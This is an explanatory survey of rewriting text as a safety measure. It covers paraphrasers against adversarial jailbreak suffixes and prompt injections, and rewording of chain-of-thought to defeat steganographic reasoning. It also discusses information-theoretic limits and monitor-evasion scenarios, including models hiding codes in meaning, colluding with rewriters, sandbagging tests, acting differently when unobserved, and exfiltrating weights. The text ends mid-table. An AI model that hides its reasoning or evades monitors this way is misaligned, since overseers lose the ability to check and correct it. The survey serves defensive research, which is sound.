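# Paraphrasing and summarizing text as a safety measure in AI systems

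## What a rewriting step is and where it is placed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text. Several proposals for making them safer place a second model, the rewriter, between a text and its next reader. The rewriter composes a new version of the text and passes on only that version. The next reader may be another model, the same model a moment later, or a person.

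The proposals rely on the fact that the same meaning can be worded in many ways. In *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a post on an AI safety research forum, Ray (2022) gave the example of a hungry person, who can say "My stomach is grumbling" or "I could use a snack" and convey roughly the same thing. The choice of wording can therefore carry something extra, such as a signal to a reader who knows what to look for, or a run of characters that happens to push a model into behavior its developers trained it to avoid. A rewriter that keeps the meaning but chooses its own words should destroy the extra part without having to find it. One commenter on Ray's post pointed out a drawback, which is that people infer moods and personalities from these same small differences.

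Many people have read a rewriter's output without knowing it. According to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the reasoning ChatGPT displays while it works is a summary of the model's actual reasoning, which normally stays hidden.

### Paraphrases, summaries and filters

A paraphrase changes the wording and tries to keep all of the meaning. A summary is shorter and drops part of the meaning on purpose. The difference is easiest to see on a single text, in this case an invented note from a factory:

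> The pump on line 3 failed at 02:14 on Tuesday, about forty minutes after Okafor replaced the seal. She thinks the seal was probably the cause, though the pressure log has a gap between 01:50 and 02:05. No one was injured. The spare pump is running at 80 percent, and the new part should arrive on Friday.

A paraphrase might read:

> The line 3 pump stopped working at 02:14 on Tuesday, about 40 minutes after Okafor fitted a new seal. Her best guess is that the seal caused the failure, but pressure readings are missing from 01:50 to 02:05. Nobody was hurt. A backup pump will cover at 80 percent until the replacement part arrives, which should be Friday.

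And a summary:

> The line 3 pump failed early on Tuesday after a seal replacement. There were no injuries. A spare is running, and a new part arrives on Friday.

What each version lost:

- The paraphrase lost most of the author's free choices of word, such as "replaced" and "spare," and some of the phrasing within sentences. It also lost some accuracy, because the note never claimed that the backup would run only until the part came in.
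- The summary lost the exact time, the forty-minute interval, Okafor's name, her opinion about the cause, the gap in the pressure log and the pump's reduced output. A part that "should arrive" on Friday now simply arrives.

The summary is good enough for most readers, but it doesn't mention the missing fifteen minutes, which is the most interesting fact for someone investigating the failure. It also gives no sign that anything was left out.

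Suppose the note's writer had agreed with a friend that "replaced" would mean one thing and "fitted" another. This is a wording channel, in which format, word choice or syntax carries a hidden message without changing the text's meaning. The paraphrase removed that message. If they had instead agreed that any mention of the spare pump was the signal, they would have been using a meaning channel, in which the choice of facts or methods carries the message. A faithful paraphrase has to mention the spare pump, so it preserves the signal. The summary happens to preserve it too.

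A filter, unlike a rewriter, either passes a text unchanged or blocks it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists the two methods separately in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. One heading covers systems that detect harmful exchanges and end them, and another covers "input modification," its term for paraphrasing and similar changes to a prompt. If a filter fails to recognize an attack, the attack reaches the model unchanged. A rewriter doesn't need to recognize attacks, but it alters every text it receives, including harmless ones. NIST warns that this may be expensive and may reduce the model's performance.

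Some defenses are borderline cases of rewriting. The sanitizer in *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defense for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), edits incoming text by fixed rules, without calling a model. It removes forged message headers and replaces suspicious passages with placeholders. It leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so it works more like a filter applied to parts of a document. The defense in *Render Before Reading* (2026) keeps the wording and turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Neither is a rewriter in the sense relevant to the evidence on paraphrasing and summarizing.

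### The four positions

The most familiar place for a rewriter is in front of the model, where it guards against outside adversaries. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it learned to refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a request to play a character without scruples. Others are found by a program that attaches a string of characters to a forbidden request, varies the string, and keeps the variations that make the model more likely to begin its reply with something like "Sure." The resulting string, called an adversarial suffix, often looks like gibberish. NIST notes that a suffix that works on a model with public weights can also work on closed commercial models. The rewriter should keep the request and drop the suffix, so that the model receives a plain forbidden request and can refuse it. Role-play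 is a harder case because the trick is part of what the prompt means.

Models also read material that the user did not write. A prompt injection consists of instructions that an attacker hides in such material, say an email or a web page, to redirect the model, and the user is often the victim. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. *Render Before Reading* points out that any email sender, web-page author or collaborator on a shared document can plant such instructions. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a code comment that tells an agent to upload the user's private security key. They tested 19 models, with a second model judging the outcomes. Attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average, ranging from 3.2 percent for the most resistant model to 41.9 percent for the least resistant.

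A strict paraphrase seems poorly suited to stopping prompt injections, because it can preserve the injected instruction in different words. *CausalArmor* (2026) instead uses a sanitizing model that is prompted to remove commands and hidden text and return only the facts relevant to the user's request. This model is a summarizer, since it deliberately leaves out some of the text's meaning.

A rewriter can also work inside a model's reasoning, where the possible adversary is the model itself. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer and reread it as they go. This text, called a chain of thought, is useful to a monitor, a model or person that checks an AI system's text or actions for misuse or misbehavior. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging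 Face. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the activity if it had been running.

Monitoring of this kind depends on the text meaning what it appears to mean. Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking text, would defeat it, as would other kinds of encoded reasoning that human readers cannot follow. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes one remedy, in which a separate language model that is not updated during training rewords the chain of thought before the original model answers or reasons further. The rewording should remove any hidden code while keeping the steps of the argument. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, add that the rewriter should be too weak to read, and so to preserve, a hidden message.

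It is uncertain how much of this happens today. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and had more control over its chain of thought than earlier models. Google DeepMind said the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than before but showed no spontaneous obfuscation. Davies and Bearman, who collected these disclosures, distinguish the ability to disguise reasoning from its use.

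A rewriter can be placed between one model's output and another model's training, where there may be no adversary. Developers often train a model on text that another model produced, a practice called distillation. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that such text can pass on traits of the first model that don't appear in the text's content. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it for something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. They train a student model on the numbers and ask it about animals. The student may also show a fondness for cats, most consistently when both models derive from the same model.

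A preference for cats is harmless, but other experiments have transmitted misaligned behavior in the same way. A rewriter in this position should let the student learn the skills in the data without picking up the trait. Its success depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler and He (2026) found that when the biased model itself writes the paraphrases, even faithful ones pass on its preference.

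A rewriter placed before a monitor condenses records of AI use, which are enormous, to help reveal misuse that shows only across many interactions. For example, a request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, an operation that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a single click isn't enough to tell which. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. They summarize individual interactions first and then summarize the summaries. The likely adversary is a user who is misusing the system and may also write text meant to mislead the summarizer, but it could also be the monitored model. The rewriter must preserve traces of harm as evidence while removing most of the harmless detail, whereas in the other positions it is meant to remove something harmful.

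Sometimes a monitor needs a rewrite more because the text is hard to understand than because it is long. When OpenAI reported on one case of misaligned agent activity, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts of the agents' reasoning, presumably because the excerpts were hard to read, as Davies and Bearman suggest. Readers who need these interpretations will have trouble checking them against the originals.

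### Origins of the idea

Ray's post of August 2022 described how hidden messages might arise without anyone intending them. In the training loop Ray imagined, a model writes many chains of thought, an outside measure selects those that lead to good results, and the model trains on them. At first, small choices of wording are random. Some will correlate by chance with useful information, and training will then strengthen those correlations.

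A commenter named Hoagy, who had already been working on a similar problem, proposed a rewriter, a language model trained to restate the reasoning in a different format while keeping the meaning as close to the original as possible. Ray replied that researchers should demonstrate the problem before studying remedies. Another commenter doubted the mechanism, arguing that a model could more easily put useful information into the content of its reasoning, which a paraphrase would preserve, than into odd grammar.

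Tests followed in 2023. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues reworded the beginning of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues paraphrased prompts that contained adversarial suffixes. Roger and Greenblatt hid messages in text and tried to read them after the text was rewritten. By 2025, Anthropic was using the summarization method of Sumers and colleagues to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer.

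Ray's worry gained some support the same year. Skaf and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, trained models against monitors that penalized specific strings in the reasoning. The models could learn general ways of encoding their reasoning, and they applied them to strings that had not been penalized.

### What to ask of the evidence

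A gibberish suffix on a prompt and a year of user records have little in common, and we can't use a single score to compare a rewriter's work on the two. But three questions apply to both. The first is what the rewriting removed, and whether the experimenters measured this directly or inferred it from a model's behavior. The second is what the rewriting distorted, as when the factory paraphrase invented an end date for the backup pump. The third is what happened once someone adapted to the rewriting.

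Adaptation is the hardest of these to test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defense and designs around it. NIST observes that new defenses often appear very powerful until someone tries a kind of attack their inventors had not foreseen. It therefore asks researchers to try to break their own proposals, which takes time and which many don't do thoroughly. When the rewriter is applied to a model's reasoning, the model itself can also adapt. Schulz points out that if the rewriter runs during training, the model might learn an encoding that survives the rewriting.

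## What theory says a rewrite can and cannot remove

Information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives an upper bound on how much of a hidden message can survive rewriting. For rewrites that keep the meaning, it also gives a lower bound, an amount that no paraphraser can remove. Both bounds take only a few lines to derive.

### From message to decoder

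Four things follow one another: the hidden message M, the original text X that carries it, the rewritten text Y, and the decoder's guess D at what the message was. The rewriter works only from X and the decoder only from Y, so they form a chain:

M → X → Y → D

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A message picked at random from sixteen possibilities has an entropy of 4 bits, because four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

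I(M; Y) = H(M) − H(M | Y)

Here H(M | Y) is the uncertainty about the message M that remains after someone reads the rewritten text Y. If reading Y narrows the sixteen possible messages to four equally likely ones, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, and Y carries 2 bits of information about M.

The ceiling is a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality:

I(M; D) ≤ I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

A rewrite can't reveal anything about the message M that the original text didn't, because anyone who holds the original can run the rewriter on it. Each step in the chain therefore either reduces the information about M or leaves it unchanged.

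Roger and Greenblatt define capacity as I(M; D), the quantity at the left end, which is the number of hidden bits a reader can recover after rewriting. To estimate it, they count how often the decoder recovers the whole message and assume that every failure yields a random wrong message. For a 4-bit message that gets through half the time, their formula gives about 1.05 bits. This is less than half of the 4 bits because nothing marks which decoded messages are correct. The method underestimates capacity when a failed attempt still gets part of the message right.

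The ceiling holds only if the rewriter has no other source of information about M. For example, if the hidden message is an intermediate result in a math problem, a rewriter that also sees the problem might work out the result itself and write it into the text.

The theorem also concerns an ideal decoder with unlimited computing power. A French text and its English translation hold much the same information, but a reader who knows only English gets far more from the translation. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. They trained a small paraphraser on reasoning that used code words for the two faces of a coin. They rewarded it for narrowing the gap between what an insider, a model that knew the code, could get from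 the text and what an outsider could, and penalized it if the insider's answer changed. The paraphraser learned to make the reasoning more useful to the outsider while leaving it just as useful to the insider, which shows that a rewriter can also deal with a hidden message by exposing it.

### Splitting a text into wording and meaning

The floor requires a way to separate what a text means from how its author put it. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, use a definition from earlier work by Niu and Zhang. They sort all possible expressions into classes of synonyms, with each expression in exactly one class, and treat the class as the meaning. Call the meaning S. Because a text determines its own class, its entropy splits exactly in two:

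H(X) = H(S) + H(X | S)

The first term is the entropy of the meaning. The second is the uncertainty about wording that remains once the meaning is known. So the meaning never has more entropy than the text, and the two entropies are equal when every meaning has only one possible wording.

Suppose a model is solving a pair of simultaneous equations. It can use substitution or elimination, and it can introduce the answer with "so" or "therefore." If it makes both choices at random, there are four equally likely texts and H(X) is 2 bits, one for the method and one for the word. The model could hide a bit in either choice or in both:

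| Where the message is | Bits in the original | Bits after an ideal paraphrase | Bits after a summary giving only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" or "therefore" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitution or elimination | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both choices | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An ideal paraphrase picks "so" or "therefore" afresh, without regard to the original, but it must still describe the method that the model used.

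The general result follows from applying the data-processing inequality once more. If the paraphrase keeps the meaning, a reader can obtain S from Y, so Y must reveal at least as much about the message as S does. Together with the ceiling, this gives

I(M; S) ≤ I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

A meaning-preserving paraphrase can remove at most the part of a message that depends on wording alone. Any information that the message shares with the text's meaning survives. *Hand and Brain*, by Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion about messages that a model encodes in its choice of strategy, algorithm or story.

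A summary can go below this floor because it leaves out some of the meaning, but the monitor then can't see what was left out. In the example, someone who reads only the answer can't be misled by the choice of method, and can't check the method either.

Actual paraphrasers also fall short of the ideal on wording. If a writer encodes one bit in the choice between "so" and "therefore", and the paraphraser keeps the original word three times out of four, about 0.19 bits remain. Even a leak this small can matter in a long text, because the writer can repeat the bit. If nine such choices carry the same bit, a decoder that takes the majority will be right about 95 percent of the time.

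Codes in meaning are harder to remove, but they aren't better for the sender in every respect. Huo and Xiang, who study communication systems in general rather than chatbots, describe hiding as a game. The hider commits to a strategy, and then an attacker, here the rewriter, alters the signal within limits on how much its form and meaning may change. The hider's payoff is the information that the receiver gets about the hidden codeword, minus the information that the codeword has to share with the original content. The subtraction accounts for the difficulty of fitting a secret into material that already has a meaning. Huo and Xiang prove that if the model allows no leeway for approximate meanings, a code in meaning can't hold more than an ordinary one, since there are fewer meanings than expressions.

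All of this depends on who decides which texts mean the same thing. The forum post *Some thoughts on protecting against LLM steganography* describes a paraphraser as a device that replaces each text with another that a human would understand in the same way. A person may treat "a dog crossed the street" and "a dog traveled across the street" as interchangeable, while a model may respond to them differently. Two strings of nonsense may be equally meaningless to people and still differ in ways that are useful to a model. For oversight, texts should be grouped as human readers would group them, but no one has an exact list of those groups.

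### Structural, syntactic and semantic channels

Anwar and colleagues distinguish three kinds of channel by where the signal is located. In a structural channel, the signal is in the formatting or the way characters appear, as when the writer of a postcard leaves two spaces after each full stop as an agreed sign for "I'm well". In a syntactic channel, the signal is a choice of word or phrasing, such as "big" over "large". In a semantic channel, the signal is part of what the postcard says, such as a mention of the trams. Structural and syntactic channels are both wording channels, and a semantic channel is a meaning channel.

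Models have learned to use both kinds of wording channel under training pressure. In experiments by Skaf and colleagues, some models replaced forbidden characters with near-identical ones, and some replaced forbidden words with synonyms.

In principle, a paraphrase removes structural and syntactic signals and preserves semantic ones. In practice, a language model may copy the layout or key terms of the text it is rewriting. Anwar and colleagues found that several formatting and word-choice signals were still readable after a light paraphrase of loan summaries. Some features are also hard to classify as structural or semantic. The order of two steps in a program, for example, may be a matter of taste or may determine whether the program works. Anwar and colleagues also note that even in a math solution, the approach a model tries first could be a signal.

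### How capable the rewriter should be

Roger and Greenblatt want a rewriter too weak to read hidden messages, but such a rewriter will fail in other ways, and they describe two. It may understand a text perfectly and still be unable to produce a substitute. If a program contains a large prime number for cryptography, for instance, the rewriter may recognize that the number could be a message but be unable to find another suitable prime. It may also not understand the text well enough to know what is safe to change, as with the two steps in a program.

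Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) write in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a "dumb" paraphraser might miss important things, while a smart one, such as a copy of the model under suspicion, might also be misaligned and collude with it.

A writer and a rewriter can collude without exchanging a message. The biased rewriter in Gisler and He's experiment had its own source of information about M, so the ceiling didn't apply. A rewriter therefore needs to be both independent of the writer and unable to read its codes.

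The requirements that a rewriter be weak and that it be strong conflict because different hidden messages are destroyed in different ways. Paraphrasing destroys a message encoded in the choice of synonyms unless the rewriter notices it and deliberately keeps it, so a weak rewriter works well here. But a good paraphrase normally keeps names, so a message hidden in an invented name or acronym survives unless the rewriter notices it and removes it, which a weak rewriter is poorly suited to do.

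Roger and Greenblatt offer a rough estimate for the names. Suppose a text hides n bits, and the decoder spots the message a fraction q of the time. The rewriter is equally good at spotting it, but the two succeed on unrelated occasions. The message gets through when the decoder spots it, with probability q, and the rewriter doesn't, with probability 1 − q. The capacity is then approximately

nq(1 − q)

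In the tests with acronyms, the message length n is 30. If both models spot the message half the time, the capacity is 30 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5 bits. If both spot it 90 percent of the time, 2.7 bits still get through on average. If both models improve equally, the capacity falls below 1 bit only when each spots the message about 97 percent of the time. Equal skill isn't enough for the defender because the writer can always choose a longer message.

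If the rewriter is weaker and spots the message only 20 percent of the time, while the decoder spots it 90 percent of the time, the capacity rises to 30 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 21.6 bits. This calculation assumes that the two models' successes are independent. If the rewriter spotted and removed every message that the decoder could spot, nothing would get through. A copy of the decoder is the model most likely to spot the same messages, but it also has the most opportunity to collude.

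Roger and Greenblatt propose reducing the rewriter's work with an evaluator that penalizes text that looks hard to paraphrase. It might penalize an unusual example where a standard one exists, or a program that uses a prime number that isn't from a common library. This would also narrow some meaning channels, because the writer would have fewer free choices of content.

They also assume that developers train the rewriter after finishing the writer's training, so the rewriter can adapt to the writer's codes but the writer can't adapt to the rewriter. The order is the same in Huo and Xiang's game, where the hider moves first. It no longer holds if the rewriter operates while the writer is still in training, which is the situation Schulz warned about. Even with the favorable order, Roger and Greenblatt worry that the best model that can't do steganography may one day be so far behind the best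 model in use that its paraphrases ruin the text.

### Paraphrase invariance

Besides estimating how much information a hidden message could carry, we can ask whether a model needs one. If the model's performance depends on information in the wording of its reasoning, rewording that reasoning should make it perform worse.

Sheffield and colleagues use this idea in discussing opaque serial depth, roughly the longest run of computation a model can perform without passing through a step that humans can interpret. A written chain of thought normally counts as such a step. As a stricter standard, they consider requiring paraphrase invariance, under which a model "should have similar behaviour and performance" when every intermediate piece of its reasoning is paraphrased.

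The proposed paraphraser would be more aggressive than an ordinary one, removing anything without a clear meaning to humans. For example, if a 20-digit number appeared in the reasoning with no visible source, the paraphraser could replace it with a random number. It would reword the whole chain of thought after every step or every few steps, and the model would continue from the new version.

If the text is reworded only occasionally, the model can do a long stretch of hidden reasoning and state the result in plain words before the next paraphrase. The paraphrase then destroys the hidden steps, which the model no longer needs, but preserves the result. Frequent rewording avoids this but takes more computation, because a model normally stores its computations on earlier text for reuse and has to redo them when the text changes. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues think the full procedure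 would suit only special cases, such as important security applications.

Even if paraphrasing a model's reasoning doesn't change its behavior in tests, the model could still use hidden reasoning on rare occasions. It might behave identically with and without paraphrasing in thousands of tests and use a code once, to copy its own weights out of the company's control. The test is better at catching sabotage that has to occur often. If a model needed careful hidden reasoning to spoil a research paper, and had to spoil many papers to do serious harm, developers could paraphrase its reasoning in a random sample of cases and compare the results.

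One could train a small model to encode arbitrary strings of bits as ordinary sentences, chosen so that the bits survive paraphrasing. A larger model could then pass its internal states through these sentences. Paraphrasing would not affect its reasoning at all, yet what the sentences appear to say would have nothing to do with what the model was computing. A rewrite that preserves meaning cannot remove this code, because the code is entirely in the meaning.

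Sheffield and colleagues leave paraphrase invariance out of their main definition because developers can't determine it before training a model and it may not hold strongly even for current models. They still recommend that AI companies measure it.

### The steganographic gap

Paraphrasing preserves any code carried by a text's meaning, so a test based on paraphrasing can't rule such codes out. Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that leaves the text unchanged and compares two models: the receiver, which may be able to decode the text, and the sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that can't. Each model attempts a task with and without the suspect text, and its improvement measures how much usable information it gets from the text. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's.

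Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each answer 50 percent of questions correctly without the text. With the text, the receiver reaches 90 percent and the sentinel reaches 60 percent. They improve by 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalized gap of 0.75, which means three quarters of the receiver's gain from the text was unavailable to the sentinel.

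The measure applies equally to codes in formatting, wording and meaning, and it doesn't require a sample of text known to contain no code. It also weights messages by their usefulness, so a single bit can produce a large gap if it decides the answer, and a long message irrelevant to the task produces none.

The same design gives the gap several weaknesses. A positive value may mean only that the sentinel is less capable than the receiver, so Anwar and colleagues suggest checking whether it persists with several strong sentinels. A receiver that suspects a test can shrink the gap by deliberately doing badly. The result also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them.

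Another of their proofs concerns missing context. Suppose the correct answer is yes or no, and a fair coin flip, with heads for yes and tails for no, matches it only by chance. The hidden message indicates whether the coin matches the answer. Without the coin, the message doesn't help even a model that can decode it, so an auditor's test will find a gap of zero. A model that has both the message and the coin can work out the answer. The coin could stand for anything in deployment that the auditor failed to reproduce, such as a sign that no one is testing the model.

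### Would a model find a code in meaning?

One could object that the floor only describes what is possible, and that models are unlikely to invent elaborate codes based on meaning without help. Sheffield and colleagues lean toward this view. A model could in principle reason with a secret dictionary in which "good" means "bad", and so on for the rest of the language, but they think it would be difficult for a model to stumble on a sophisticated version.

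*Some thoughts on protecting against LLM steganography* argued that paraphrasing would be almost useless against capable models, and a debate under the post gives a more detailed reason. If a sentence about writing unit tests also prompts a model to think about sabotaging them, a reworded version should prompt the same thought. Paraphrasing would then limit honest and dishonest reasoning equally, and the model would learn to write more.

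A commenter replied with the example of a model that has to write code that looks sound but contains a subtle flaw. Inventing the flaw takes 300 steps of reasoning, compared with 100 for honest code. If each step has ten equivalent wordings, the model can hide about 3.3 bits per step in its choice of wording without constraining the visible argument. A paraphraser changes the wording, so the hidden message must depend on what each step means. Every step then has to advance the secret plan and also make sense as the next step in an honest attempt. A model that already had both arguments in full could match them up, but it is writing out the reasoning because it doesn't have them yet. The post's author eventually agreed that a paraphraser would confine scheming to a single forward pass, the computation that produces one word or piece of a word.

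This is a good argument against long hidden calculations, but it doesn't apply to what the commenter called "subtle strategic bias," in which a misaligned model pursues sensible but fruitless ideas when it is supposed to be helping with safety research. The model's goals are already in its weights and every prompt can activate them, so it needs no code to do this, and rewording its text does nothing to stop it.

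Short codes are also easier to find than long ones. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that encoded reasoning is very rare in the text that models learn from, but point out that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, can produce behavior that no human text contains. They cite a 2017 image-translation system that learned to hide information in its pictures, though no one had trained it to, because this helped it reconstruct the originals.

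The closest evidence on meaning comes from models that summarized loan applications and then made decisions from those summaries. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model for using a positive tone for one nationality and a negative tone for another. An untrained model could predict the decision from the tone just as well, so the code was public and the gap wasn't positive. Anwar and colleagues had also rewarded this code directly. But they report that in an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning first produced a public code based on tone and then, after much more training, a private one that an untrained model couldn't read as well.

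The nationality in these experiments is a single bit, far less information than a 300-step plan contains. The reply is therefore most convincing for hidden reasoning that needs many steps, and much less so for a signal that only has to change one decision. As Anwar and colleagues concede, codes that arise in training may also be noisier than those that experimenters plant, which would make them easier for an imperfect paraphrase to damage.

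## Tests of paraphrased prompts against fixed attacks

In most tests of prompt rewriting, experimenters build jailbreaks against an undefended model, then put a rewriter in front of it and count how many of the jailbreaks still work. The attacks are fixed, meaning that nobody revises them once the rewriter is in place.

### Why a suffix is brittle

The usual attack in these tests is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It searches for an adversarial suffix over hundreds of steps by replacing single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. It chooses each token for its effect in combination with all the others, but never tests whether the suffix still works after someone alters it.

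Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) showed in *SmoothLLM* that small changes can defeat GCG, an attack that adds a suffix of apparent gibberish to a prompt. The unaltered attack succeeded 98 percent of the time on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2, two open models of that year. Randomly changing a tenth of the suffix's characters could push success below 1 percent. A paraphrase changes far more. To preserve the attack, the rewriter would have to copy the suffix token for token while rewording everything around it.

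### The original experiment

Jain and colleagues generated suffixes of 20 tokens, with 500 steps of optimization against two small models at once, Vicuna and Guanaco. Their rewriter was GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, which they simply told to paraphrase the sentences it received, in at most 100 tokens. The paraphrases went to Vicuna, Guanaco and a third model, Alpaca. Jain and colleagues report these attack success rates:

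| Target model | Request with suffix | Same, after paraphrasing | Request without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Measured against the baseline in the last column, paraphrasing removed the suffix's whole effect on Vicuna and about 97 percent of it on Guanaco. Guanaco still complied a third of the time after paraphrasing, but it complied nearly as often when there was no suffix. Alpaca refused almost nothing even without the suffix, so the suffix had little effect for paraphrasing to remove. On Vicuna, paraphrasing never turned a failed attack into a successful one.

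To measure how paraphrasing affects answers to ordinary prompts, Jain and colleagues paraphrased instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of answer quality. Performance dropped by about 10 percent for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15 percent for Guanaco. Part of the loss occurred because GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and replied with thanks for the information. Jain and colleagues suspected that the loss would be larger for prompts containing worked examples for the model to imitate. They recommended paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector had flagged, so that a false alarm would lead to a slightly worse answer rather than a refusal.

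### Three ways a paraphrase can stop an attack

A lower success rate doesn't show what stopped the attack. The paraphrase may garble or drop the attack's suffix. The rewriter, which usually has safety training, may refuse to paraphrase the request. Or the rewriter may state the request so plainly that the target model recognizes it and refuses.

Alpaca complied with 95 percent of plain harmful requests but only 88 percent of paraphrased ones. Deleting the attack suffix can't explain a rate below the plain one. The rate was lower because GPT-3.5, the rewriter, sometimes returned an apology instead of a paraphrase. Jain and colleagues count this as a second benefit, since an attack then has to get past the training of two models. But a rewriter that refuses requests is acting as a filter, and it can also refuse harmless ones. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds that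 the rewriter may need defending too.

Whether the target model refuses matters at least as much as the paraphrasing. The same paraphraser rewrote the prompts for all three models, but the attack success rate after paraphrasing ranged from 5 percent on Vicuna to 88 percent on Alpaca. If the paraphraser passes on a plain forbidden request, the target must still refuse it.

Some rewriters turn the suffix into a readable instruction instead of garbling it. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) examined how a larger Vicuna model paraphrased 100 prompts with GCG suffixes. In 17 cases the suffix was gone. In the other 83, Vicuna had turned the gibberish into the kinds of instructions people use when they write jailbreaks by hand. About 25 paraphrases asked for a particular output format, such as a poem, and 23 recast the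 request as a coding task. The rest changed the tone, the language or the role the model should play.

In a second test, these readings tended to match how the model had responded to the original prompts. Evaluators saw the model's response to one prompt and two paraphrases, one made from that prompt and one from a prompt with the same request but a different suffix. They matched the response to the right paraphrase 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So a suffix that looks meaningless to a person may carry some meaning for a model, and a faithful paraphrase can preserve it. Still, when Ji and colleagues used Vicuna's own paraphrases as a defense, GCG's success rate fell from 100 to 12 percent, which suggests that the exact tokens mattered more than the instruction they hinted at. The effect also depends on which model does the paraphrasing, since Jain and colleagues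 found that GPT-3.5 ignored the suffix in most cases.

### Relatives of paraphrasing

A cheaper way to exploit gibberish is to detect it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, and less likely tokens would raise it. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The filter caught at least 99 percent of GCG prompts on each of five models. It also flagged about 6 percent of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions, or 9 percent when it checked the text in windows of ten tokens. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*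 (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well on gibberish hidden in emails but poorly on attacks written in normal language.

Retokenization splits the same text into different tokens, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". At the best setting that Jain and colleagues found, GCG's success rate fell from 79 to 52 percent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 percent on Guanaco, but didn't fall on Falcon. Vicuna also complied with more plain harmful requests, 11 percent instead of 6. Jain and colleagues infer that safety training on normally tokenized text transfers poorly to unusual tokenizations. Retokenization stopped fewer attacks than paraphrasing did, and it still lowered AlpacaEval scores.

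SmoothLLM adds random typing errors. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each, collects the model's responses and takes a majority vote on whether they amount to a jailbreak. It then returns one of the responses on the winning side. If a single altered copy fails as a jailbreak with probability α, then N copies together defeat the attack with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

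If each altered copy of a prompt has an 80 percent chance of stopping the attack (α = 0.8), a vote over ten copies stops it 99.4 percent of the time. If α = 0.3, the vote stops it only 15 percent of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy, because the attack still succeeds on most copies.

Using more than six altered copies of each prompt, Robey and colleagues cut the success rate of GCG suffixes to below 1 percent on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Just two copies cut it from 98 to 14 percent on Vicuna. The defense only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps revising a readable jailbreak until another complies, on Vicuna and GPT-4. The errors added to the copies also make the model less accurate on harmless prompts. In one configuration, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 77.4 to 71.9 percent. A variant that answers the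 original prompt whenever the vote across copies finds no jailbreak avoided the loss on an instruction-following test.

Semantic smoothing keeps the vote but replaces the typing errors with rewrites. Ji and colleagues prompted the target model itself to correct spelling, change verbs to the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate, summarize, paraphrase or reformat. They also trained a small network to choose among these for each prompt. Their results for Vicuna-13B include AutoDAN, a program that evolves handwritten jailbreaks into more effective ones:

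| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
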